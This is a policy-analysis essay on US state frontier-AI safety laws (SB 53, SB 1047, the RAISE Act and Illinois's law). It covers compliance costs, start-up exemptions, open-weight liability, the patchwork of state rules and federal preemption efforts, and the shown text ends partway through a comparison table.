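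Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 on 19 December 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described the company as the first major developer to do so. Anthropic could move early because it had published a similar policy for years. A company without one would have had to decide which abilities were dangerous, design tests for them and agree on safeguards before it could write its plan.

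Gounardes and Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, used Europe as evidence that it was feasible. In *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), they pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had voluntarily signed the EU's Code of Practice. Companies would not have volunteered for duties they thought impossible, but the signatures show only that these companies preferred the Code to the alternatives the EU AI Act left them, and Meta refused to sign. The comparison is also weak evidence about the cost of audits, because the Code lets providers assess themselves in some cases. The trade association CCIA made that point in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), arguing that compulsory audits would add "inflexible compliance costs without increasing safety".

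SB 53 adds some new work, such as incident reports, an anonymous channel for employees' warnings and regular summaries about internal use. The law firm ZwillGen, which advises companies on such matters, expected in *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) that some developers might have to overhaul their existing policies. Publishing a policy is also riskier when a law requires it. OpenAI's missing risk tiers, which would have been an embarrassment in 2024, became a possible violation in 2026.

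The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations CCIA and TechNet focused on that legal risk. In a joint letter quoted by the California Legislature, they complained that a company could owe $1 million for "a possible paperwork error". They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a mistake before any penalty. The $1 million is a maximum, and a court would be unlikely to impose it for a typing error. Still, a chance to correct harmless mistakes would have had little downside for the state. A grace period for every violation would be harder to defend, since a company could release a model and wait two months to publish its safety report.

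If the duties mostly repeat what leading companies already do, it is fair to ask why the law is needed. Anthropic's answer was that developers might otherwise cut back their safety work as competition grew. Bores argued in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that a race to market puts careful companies at a disadvantage, so a legal minimum protects them. This is a good argument, but it raises the estimate of the law's cost. A company that would have dropped its tests next year to catch up with a rival must now keep paying for them, as the law intends, in addition to paying for the new paperwork.

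### The same cost for a large company and a start-up

The Future Society's figures suggest that compliance costs hardly grow with the size of the model. Between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, training compute rises a hundredfold, while the estimated cost of compliance rises by about 70%. A company has to write one framework whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Economists call this a fixed cost, and its weight depends on the revenue that has to cover it:

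share of revenue = F / R

A fixed compliance cost is a larger share of revenue for a smaller company. The Future Society puts the cost at $1.5 million for a model trained with 10^26 operations. If a company releases one such model a year, that is 0.3% of yearly revenue for a firm with $500 million in revenue and 30% for a start-up with $5 million.

| Assumed yearly cost | Revenue of $5 million | Revenue of $500 million | Revenue of $50 billion |
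|---|---|---|---|
| $562,000 (top of Rinehart's first-year range, at $200 an hour) | 11% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $1.5 million (The Future Society, one model at 10^26 operations) | 30% | 0.3% | 0.003% |
| $5 million (a deliberately high assumption) | 100% | 1% | 0.01% |

Relative to its size, the start-up's burden is a hundred times that of the $500 million firm, whichever estimate is right. That is reason enough for legislators to exempt small companies, even without a precise cost figure. Large companies can also spread the cost over many products and probably employ compliance lawyers already, while a start-up with 15 engineers might have to take two of them off the product.

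The example exaggerates the burden on a start-up that could train a model with 10^26 operations. Such a company would have raised a great deal of money from investors, so its revenue would be a poor measure of what it could afford. If it spent $100 million on the training run, $1.5 million would be a minor addition. The 30% figure is accurate for a typical start-up, but a typical start-up doesn't train frontier models, so these laws would not cover it even without a revenue test.

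### Do the exemptions protect start-ups?

SB 1047 exempted small companies by setting a minimum training cost for the models it covered. According to Brookings, legislators added this minimum because computing gets cheaper, and a threshold based only on computing operations would eventually have covered companies of modest means. Opponents often described the bill as if the exemption did not exist. Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs"; the final text set a $10 million minimum. Who is responsible for a modified model is a separate question.

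SB 53 lets small frontier developers publish a much shorter report and exempts them from its penalties, so critics have a better argument about what happens as these companies grow. A start-up that succeeds will eventually pass $500 million in revenue and take on all the obligations of a large developer. It can also lose its exemption at once if a large company buys control of it, because the law adds together the revenue of a company and its affiliates.

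Brookings reports a worry that companies will arrange their affairs to stay just below the revenue threshold. On the figures above, that would be foolish. A company with $499 million in revenue would save perhaps $1.5 million a year by refusing to grow, and a firm of that size would not find it hard to add $2 million of new sales at a healthy profit margin. A stricter law would give companies more reason to stay below the threshold, but the yearly cost would have to reach tens of millions of dollars before many would turn down business to avoid it.

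Exempt companies may still pay indirectly. ZwillGen expects these laws to shape contracts, investors' due diligence and customers' expectations even for organisations they don't cover. A bank that buys software from a start-up might ask for a safety framework because the largest AI companies have one. Some venture capitalists have said that such expectations could raise costs for the companies they fund, though Brookings found that others see good governance as a sign of a stable business.

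This could well happen, but nobody has measured it, and the laws also make it easier to handle. A start-up that builds on another company's model can send the bank the transparency report that SB 53 requires the developer to publish. Before the law, the bank might have asked the start-up questions about the model that only the developer could answer.

### Do large companies gain from the rules?

Regulatory capture happens when the companies a law is supposed to control shape it to their own advantage. In this debate, critics usually mean that large AI companies welcome expensive rules because small competitors can't afford them. The idea is plausible because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a rule costs every company $5 million, a company with only $5 million in revenue would spend all of it on compliance and go out of business, leaving its larger rivals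 with less competition.

The record of who supported which bill mostly contradicts the claim that large companies back safety laws to shut out small ones. A company with that aim should have favored SB 1047 most, because it was the most demanding of the American bills. But OpenAI opposed it, and Anthropic became more supportive only after legislators had weakened it. Anthropic then endorsed the lighter SB 53, which OpenAI and Google did not oppose, according to Brookings. The large developers became friendlier as the duties shrank, which a dislike of compliance costs explains without any theory of capture.

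Illinois is the exception, since OpenAI and Anthropic both supported its law despite the compulsory audits. But the audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they can't keep a start-up out of the market. They are more likely to burden a large rival with poor records of its safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic may have wanted that, and the public might benefit too.

Much of the organised opposition came from investors and trade associations. Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and industry groups lobbied against the RAISE Act while it waited for Governor Hochul's signature. Mowshowitz noted that Andreessen Horowitz had circulated a memo against it before it passed. These investors fund start-ups, so their fear of rules that favour large companies may be sincere, but they also profit if the AI companies they hold stakes in face fewer rules of any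 kind.

SB 53's opponents made the proposal that would have hurt small developers most. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected that the law focused on large developers and ignored small ones with risky models. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models compete with those of much larger firms. They were right that small developers can build dangerous models, and Newsom's expert group had also warned against tests based on a developer's size. But if the legislature had simply removed the revenue test, small frontier developers would have had to produce the same documents as large ones.

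Capture could also happen later, when officials and auditors apply the laws. In Illinois the developer pays its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into other ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on their clients. Large companies, unlike most small ones, can also afford to comment on all proposed regulations and to hire the people who write them. The exemptions protect start-ups from the paperwork but give them no say in how officials interpret the law.

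### Delays, withdrawals and moves

In October 2025 CCIA predicted that New York's bill would "force many projects to shut down or move out of state", but it named no projects and gave no figures. It was writing about the version with a release ban, which it feared would expose the makers of freely shared models to lawsuits over how other people used them. The amended law has no such ban and is not yet in force, though developers may already be spending money to prepare for it.

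Moving out of New York would not help a developer much. The State Senate's text of the RAISE Act covers frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate "in whole or in part" in the state. A developer that closed its New York office would still have to produce every required document if it kept selling its model to New Yorkers. Avoiding the law would mean giving up one of the country's richest markets to save perhaps a few million dollars a year.

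California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and there is little evidence on whether it has delayed releases. OpenAI released several models under it without publishing the risk tiers it had promised, so the law evidently did not delay those releases. The federal government blocked some releases in 2026, but not under the state safety laws. A company could still have delayed a release without disclosing it. A developer that opposed SB 53 would have good reason to publicise a delay the law caused, but one that dropped a project early might never mention it.

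Stricter proposals would make delay and relocation more serious concerns. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) studied a proposed ballot measure, separate from SB 53, that would have created a commission with the power to delay some expansions of AI capability. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Developers would have covered most of this through fees, penalties and a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their Californian revenue. The office thought the measure might lead companies to change their research or investment in the state, but called that "uncertain".

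AB 1 raises the same concern because it would let the Office of Emergency Services suspend a model. A one-month suspension of a model earning $1 billion a year would cost its developer about $83 million in revenue, more than fifty times The Future Society's estimate for testing and paperwork. The suspension could easily be worth that much if it were justified, but a mistaken one would be the most expensive error that any of these laws has yet allowed a state official to make.

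## Do the rules make open-weight developers answer for other people's changes?

A state's order to suspend a model is useful only while the company controls the model. A developer gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then download a copy and run it on their own machines. The developer can't see how people use those copies, fix them or take them back. A company that keeps its weights private can do all three, because its customers' requests go through its servers.

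The developer's safeguards may not last long either. Brookings reported in 2024 that a committed person could remove them from a leading open-weight model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Pre-deployment rules are based on the assumption that people will use roughly the model the developer tested, but an open-weight developer can't promise that.

Open weights also give small companies and universities models they could never afford to train, and let outsiders examine those models for flaws. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* argues that this scrutiny improves the security of closed models too.

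### The shutdown duty

SB 1047 required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. Li wrote in August 2024 that this "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on software that somebody else might delete. Zoe Lofgren made the same point about entrepreneurs in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, instead worried in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers could not track changes to their code or ensure that an off switch worked.

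Legislators changed the duty several times. The California Legislature's draft of 5 June 2024 limited it to computers controlled by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. The draft also excluded models that a developer had licensed to anyone without negotiation, as developers do with most open-weight releases. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that this exclusion was hard to interpret.

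Later that month legislators replaced it with the shorter but more ambiguous wording, which still seemed to cover downloaded copies. In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that developers could build the switch into their own hardware and that the open-source community could "rest easy". Li wrote while the ambiguous wording was still in the bill, so Brookings did not call her claim a plain misrepresentation.

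The final text removed the ambiguity but kept one requirement for remote shutdown. A cloud company had to be able to cut off a customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, which few start-ups do, even if the customer was only using it to run someone else's open model.

Some supporters thought the legislature had conceded too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, pointed out that the June changes also meant developers no longer had to report incidents involving models outside their control. This gave open-weight developers an exception because their models were impossible to shut down, even though that is why a dangerous open model is worse than a dangerous closed one.

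### When a modified model gets a new developer

A derivative model is a copy or altered version of a model, often made by someone other than its developer. According to Brookings, the 16 May 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let a company alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. Critics were right to object, because the original developer could have had to answer for a model that had little in common with its own.

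The 5 June draft moved responsibility to anyone who fine-tuned a model with more than 25% of the computing used to train the original. A company that downloaded a model might not know how much computing the original training used, so the draft also required the original developer to supply that figure. The June committee amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations.

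In August legislators added the requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change this amount. Calvin added that people would count only their own fine-tuning, because they might not know how much an open model had been fine-tuned before they downloaded it.

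The final text from the California Legislature confirms both numbers, though it adjusts the $10 million for inflation and lets a state agency reset the number of operations from 2027. At first the $10 million would have made little difference. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3×10^25 cost $30 million, so anyone who reached the compute threshold would already have passed the spending one. The spending threshold would have mattered once computing prices fell by more than two-thirds, or if the agency had set a much lower compute threshold. The $10 million minimum met an objection Andrew Ng had raised before the August changes. In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), he warned that an unelected board could lower the compute threshold until small teams had to hire auditors.

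Below these thresholds the original developer remained responsible, and the Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It compared two figures. According to a leak, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI also said its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. For the same model, computing grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so the share of the original training is

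200,000 / 13,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000015%

The bill set its threshold at 30% of the computing used to train a model with 10^26 operations, which is about 20 million times that share. The leaked figure may be wrong, and a change in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous, but the gap is so large that better figures would hardly matter. A threshold low enough to cover a person who removes safeguards would also cover students who fine-tune models for class projects.

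The bill's final definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $2.50 to remove its safeguards was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, which legislators probably did not intend. A court could still have held the original developer responsible, because the bill also forbade releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of "materially enabling" a critical harm and required the developer's tests to address later modifications.

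### Could an open-weight developer show reasonable care?

After the amendments, the duties to shut down models and report incidents covered only what a developer controlled. The duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases still applied to derivatives, even outside the developer's control. This was the most serious objection that remained.

Critics argued that no developer could meet such a duty. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng called it "practically impossible" for a developer to ensure that nobody used its model for serious harm. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open software and models, compared an AI model to a word processor,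 whose maker can't promise that criminals won't use it to write a ransom note.

The word processor is a poor comparison because it does not materially enable a ransom note, which a kidnapper can write by hand, and the final bill did not hold a developer responsible for harm that its model had not materially enabled. The three organisations' objection about testing was stronger. The draft they criticised required a developer to identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives of its model, which meant testing models that did not exist yet.

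Ng also overstated one duty. He quoted a requirement to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" of a model and all its derivatives, but his ellipsis left out the words "controlled by the developer", which appear in the committee's June summary and in the final bill. His fear of hindsight is harder to answer, because a jury might judge a release years later, when everyone knew what had gone wrong and views of what was reasonable had changed.

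Still, a developer could have shown reasonable care by paying experts, before release, to retrain the model and try to bring out dangerous abilities, as the 5 June draft expected. If the experts failed, the developer would have had good evidence that a criminal with less skill and money would fail too. The developer could also have kept the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that there was less for anyone to bring out.

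If the experts succeeded, the developer could not rely on the model's refusals, because anyone could remove them. Brookings thought a jury might then find an unrestricted release unreasonable. SB 1047 would have made it legally risky to publish the weights of dangerous models, but not those of weaker ones. R Street's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* acknowledged that the bill banned no existing open-source model but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out". That is a fair prediction if models keep gaining dangerous abilities and defences don't keep up. Supporters of the bill would say that developers should then stop publishing those models' weights.

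### Why irreversibility supports checks before release

Lofgren predicted that the "natural response" to liability for other people's misuse would be to stop releasing open models. She cited a July 2024 federal report that advised against restricting open weights for now and recommended monitoring them for danger. Monitoring is sensible for a product that a company can recall, but released weights can't be recalled, so monitoring them can improve only the next release.

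*Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024), by Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues, centres on the argument that a company should face some accountability for deciding to release an open-weight model, because the model "can never be taken back". Many of these academics used open models in their own research. They also rejected placing all liability on whoever applies a model, since a terrorist will ignore the law.

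They went too far in arguing that if liability stops a release, the developer must believe the risk of catastrophe is too high. Liability can discourage useful open releases even if juries never make a mistake, because a developer that gives its weights away receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion to the public and $50 million to the developer, which expects $60 million in damages and legal costs. The developer will keep the weights private, although the public would have gained far more than it lost.

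Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said he valued open models and pointed to amendments that set the $10 million threshold and limited the shutdown duty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The amendments protected people who modify models but did much less for Meta, which published large models and would have remained responsible for most altered copies of any model the bill covered.

### How current laws treat open weights

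California's SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because it has no general shutdown duty and no rules on derivative models. Its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying, so an open-weight developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases the weights. A large developer's framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, but this requirement no longer matters for a model once its weights are public.

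A report is also due for "a substantially modified version" of an existing frontier model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter critical of the bill, asked whether someone else's changes could trigger that duty for the original developer, who might not know about them. The better reading is that they can't, since the duty falls on a frontier developer that is "deploying" the new version. Still, the newsletter proposed a one-sentence clarification that the state could have added without any drawback.

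SB 53 is less clear about when a person who modifies a model becomes a frontier developer. It counts a model's fine-tuning operations together with those from its original training. If that total decided who was covered, a hobbyist who made a tiny change to a frontier model would have to publish a transparency report. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the hobbyist's own operations count. On that reading, a company could retrain a frontier model with 9×10^25 operations and have no duties under SB 53, whereas SB 1047 would have made it the developer at a third of that amount. New York's amended RAISE Act has the same problem because it uses the same definitions.

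In the EU, providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence may be exempt from some of the lower-tier duties. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that open models with systemic risk face the same additional duties as closed ones.

Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model also generally becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a company that can't find out the original figure should use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3×10^24 operations. The table applies each test to a model that took 10^26 operations to train.

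| Measure | Fine-tuning that makes the modifier responsible |
|---|---|
| SB 1047, 16 May 2024 | No amount |
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | More than 2.5×10^25 operations |
| SB 1047, final text | At least 3×10^25 operations, costing over $10 million |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, on the likelier reading |
| EU guidelines, original compute known | More than about 3.3×10^25 operations |
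| EU guidelines, original compute unknown | More than about 3.3×10^24 operations |

Few modifications come close to these numbers. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission expected few to reach its one-third threshold. So in California and New York, if a stranger removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, probably nobody has to write a new safety report. The original developer has already filed one, and SB 53 does not specifically require the developer to have tested how the model behaves after retraining. Adding that requirement would be a modest change and would not make the developer answer for what strangers do later.

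### Foreign open-weight models

In August 2024 two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA (2024), warned Newsom that SB 1047 would direct users to "less safe foreign models". By 2026 many of the strongest open-weight models were Chinese even though the bill never took effect, so their rise must have had other causes. A stricter American law might still have sped it up.

Competition from abroad limits what a domestic rule can achieve. If a Chinese company has already published the weights of an equally capable model, an American company that withholds its own does little to stop criminals. Withholding them mostly affects banks and universities that want to run a model on their own computers, and they may choose the Chinese one instead. An American model that was better at refusing harmful requests would have only a small safety advantage if anyone could remove those refusals. But a bank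 might reasonably worry about hidden flaws in a model from a developer it can't hold to account.

The American laws can apply to foreign developers. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no exception for them, and New York's law covers models deployed in the state. But a company with no American office or assets could ignore a $1 million penalty. Many foreign models may also fall below the laws' compute threshold, which few known models exceed. The EU's lower threshold covers more of them, but the Commission can't recall copies already downloaded.

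There is some evidence that strict rules change what developers do. Lofgren's letter cites Meta's 2024 decision not to release its advanced multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in Europe, and attributes this to the EU's precautionary rules. But Meta was deciding where to release the models, not whether to build them. SB 53 gives developers much less reason to withhold a model, because it requires the same report for open and closed models.

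A domestic rule could do the most good when an American company is about to publish the weights of a model with abilities that no open model yet has. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. If a leading company published the weights of its newest model, attackers would get those abilities that much sooner, and software companies would have less time to fix the flaws it can find. SB 53 does not ban releases, so the company decides under its own framework whether to publish.

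## Do separate state laws multiply the burden?

Companies usually release a frontier model across the whole United States at once and can't practically build a different one for each state, so each state that passes its own law adds to the rules for the same product. Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that wants a single, light-touch federal framework, complains of a "growing and inconsistent patchwork" in which each state has its own definitions, thresholds, deadlines and enforcers. It warns that a developer could in theory face 51 laws on the same activity.

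A post for the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that, besides adding paperwork, separate state laws could let the strictest state make policy for people who can't vote there. If California requires larger pens for pigs, a farmer who wants to sell pork there can build them. But an AI company can't afford a separate months-long training run for each state, so if one state makes it train a model differently, people everywhere get the altered model.

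The cost of the paperwork depends on how much of it a company can reuse. Suppose that complying with one state's law costs F, and that adapting the work for each further state costs a. Complying with the laws of n states then costs

F + (n − 1) × a

The Future Society's estimate of $1.5 million can serve as the cost of complying with the first law. If every state required something completely different, each additional law would also cost $1.5 million, and 51 laws would cost $76.5 million. If adapting the work to each additional law cost only $100,000 (an invented figure), 51 laws would cost $6.5 million and the three existing ones $1.7 million.

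### What a company can reuse

California, New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold, the same revenue test and nearly the same list of catastrophic risks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls their transparency requirements "substantially identical". A large developer can therefore write one set of core documents for all three states, though some duties exist in only one or two of them.

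| Duty of a large developer | Can it reuse the work? | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, one document | Illinois requires it only from 2028 |
| Transparency report | Yes, one for each release | Little of substance |
| Incident report | Yes, if it meets the shortest deadline | 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 15 days in California |
| Statement of ownership and contacts | Mostly | Every two years in New York, yearly in Illinois, none in California |
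| Internal channel for employees' warnings | Yes, in California and Illinois | New York's law has no whistleblower section |
| Outside audit | No other state's audit to reuse | Illinois only, from 2028 |

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a developer discovers that a thief has used stolen model weights in an attack that injured someone. New York and Illinois would require a report by 9 a.m. on Thursday, while California would allow until 16 March. A single report sent to all three states by the Thursday deadline would satisfy each of them. If lives were still at imminent risk, the developer would have 24 hours to report in each state. CSIS says Illinois allows 15 days, as California does, but the Illinois Act sets a 72-hour deadline, and the comparison in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists 72 hours.

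None of these differences is a true conflict, because no state forbids what another requires. The audit is the largest extra duty, but a developer would owe it to Illinois even if California and New York had no such laws. The audit does give Illinois some influence over the whole country, since a company can't have its safety practices audited for one state only and everyone can read the published summary. That influence is much milder than dictating how a company trains its models.

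Penalties do multiply. If a large developer released a model without a transparency report after all three laws were in force, it could owe each state up to $1 million for a first violation, or $3 million in total. For a repeat violation, the total could reach $7 million, because New York and Illinois each raise their maximum to $3 million.

Even if three states' laws use identical wording, their attorneys general and courts might disagree about when a risk is "material" or when a framework lacks enough detail. A cautious developer would follow the strictest interpretation, but it might not know what that was until a state sued someone.

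### How New York came into line

New York nearly enacted a law that differed much more from California's. The Institute for Law & AI describes the RAISE bill as covering developers that spent at least $100 million on training, and requiring "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters that killed over 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. According to CSIS, an earlier version also covered some distilled models if the computing power to train them cost at least $5 million, probably because of concern about the Chinese company DeepSeek.

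A developer would have had trouble writing one document for both the New York bill and California's SB 53. A start-up that had spent $200 million on training but earned only $20 million a year would have needed a full safety protocol in New York and a short transparency report in California. A disaster that killed 60 people would have passed California's casualty threshold but not New York's.

The March 2026 amendment replaced the tests in New York's RAISE Act with California's. This broadened the law in some respects by lowering the casualty threshold to 50 and adding loss of control to the listed risks. But it also removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was the bill's strongest protection, so the burden on developers fell partly because New York adopted California's weaker rule.

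GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three state laws, which were passed without help from Congress, as an apparently coordinated set. CSIS also found that important state legislators had coordinated their bills and that many of the same advocacy groups had worked on them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* calls the result a "de facto national framework".

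Other lawyers, including Levi and colleagues, still call the state laws a patchwork. The word fits state AI law as a whole better than it fits the frontier laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted, and only three of those enacted are frontier laws. Laws on subjects such as chatbots and discrimination are more likely to burden the start-ups that the Free State Foundation worries about, because the frontier laws exempt small companies from most duties.

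Other states could copy the earlier laws or depart from them. CSIS reports that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses SB 53's revenue test. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced by a Republican according to the Carnegie Endowment, would instead cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on one model and $100 million on all its models in a year. It would require outside audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

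The existing laws could also diverge. New York's new office can write further rules, and if California lowers its compute threshold through AB 1, a developer will have to track two lists of covered models, as companies that also sell in Europe already do.

### Washington's attempts to stop the states

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that restricted AI models or automated decisions. Bullock points out that it would have put essentially nothing in place of those laws. Negotiators tried shortening the moratorium to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

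President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. That month the administration's AI Action Plan told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. On 11 December he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to create a group to sue states over their AI laws. The department created it on 9 January 2026, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force*.

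An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws by 11 March (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, April 2026). Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reported that the department had still not published a list.

The order deterred few legislators. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and the Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously the following spring. The Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

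In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state rules imposing "undue burdens". It argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. The proposal, described in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, would let states keep their general laws against fraud and harm to children, their control over where companies build data centres, and the right to decide how their own police and schools use AI.

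The first serious attempt to write such a law came in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The draft would preempt, or override, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years. Unlike the moratorium, it would also impose federal duties on frontier developers.

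In July Obernolte and others introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In their summary, the sponsors promise uniform national standards in place of a patchwork of state laws, as reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). In September senators were negotiating a tougher draft. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

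That Senate draft resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53. Critics of state laws had usually assumed that a national rule would be less strict, but a company that prefers one regulator to fifty might get one that can stop it from releasing models.

None of these proposals has displaced the three state laws. The Justice Department has kept the unit that sues states, though under a new name. In November it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which will absorb the unit and lead AI prosecutions (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*).

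### Challenges in court

Opponents of state AI laws often rely on the "dormant" Commerce Clause, a limit on the states that courts infer from Congress's constitutional power over interstate trade. Under this doctrine, a state may not favour its own businesses over outsiders, or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders. It adds that states don't gain the right to pass sweeping AI laws just because Congress has failed to act.

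The pig pens in the Yale post refer to a 2023 US Supreme Court case. The court rejected pork producers' challenge to a Californian ban on selling meat from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs. A state can therefore change how businesses elsewhere operate without necessarily violating the Constitution. But the post argues that, unlike a second kind of pen, a second frontier model could cost a billion dollars.

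That is a poor argument against SB 53, though it would be a good one against a state law that dictated how to train a model. SB 53 mainly requires developers to write documents, follow them and report incidents. A developer can usually do all of this without retraining a model, unless its own framework commits it to retraining. SB 53 also applies equally to developers in Texas and San Francisco, so a court would have little reason to think California was protecting local companies.

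A free-speech challenge might have a somewhat better chance. In xAI's suit over California's AB 2013, a judge thought the state could probably require a summary of training data. SB 53 goes beyond facts about data by requiring a developer to explain how it judges and manages catastrophic risks. A company could argue that the state is forcing it to publish opinions on a disputed subject. But the company chooses those opinions itself, and most leading developers had already published theirs voluntarily.

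The Justice Department has concentrated on other kinds of law. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, the only state AI law that Trump's order had named. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences in how their products affected people of different races and sexes. According to Jenner & Block, the department's complaint did not mention the law's possible effects on interstate trade, so the case did not test the patchwork argument.

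Colorado soon replaced that law with a milder one. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the administration still cited the repealed version in a July proposal against state AI laws. In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against a Minnesota ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. Neither state's law was about catastrophic risk, so these cases give little guidance on how SB 53 would fare.

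The frontier laws may also be less tempting targets, since some leading developers have supported them and only California's is in force yet.

### What Congress would be trading

Supporters of a single national rule argue that it would be simpler and more legitimate. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, told Congress that the Constitution gives it the lead role in protecting interstate commerce and that it should stop state AI mandates from reaching beyond state borders. Unlike California's legislators, members of Congress answer to voters in all fifty states. This is a strong reason for Congress to pass a national law, but it only weakly supports blocking state laws while Congress has not passed one.

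Even under national rules, a developer that sells in Europe would still have to comply with the EU AI Act, which covers more models and more risks than any American state law. CSIS notes that the EU's Code of Practice sets deadlines of two, five, ten or fifteen days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm. American and European rules differ more than the three states' laws differ from one another.

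Bullock, who favours a federal law, thinks the better reason for one is that the federal government has far more expertise and money than any state. The Great American AI Act would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, $100 million a year, whereas California expected to spend perhaps a few million administering SB 53. Federal officials could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. Bullock says that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

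Without a federal law, companies may face case-by-case federal decisions as well as state regulation. Bullock argues that in that case federal officials will keep making decisions like June's export control order against Anthropic's Fable model, with no settled process for the companies.

The draft would replace the state laws with rules that are stronger in some places and weaker in others. Future of Privacy Forum lists several differences:

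| Issue | The three state laws | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller frontier developers | Must publish transparency reports whatever their revenue | No frontier duties at $50 million in revenue or less |
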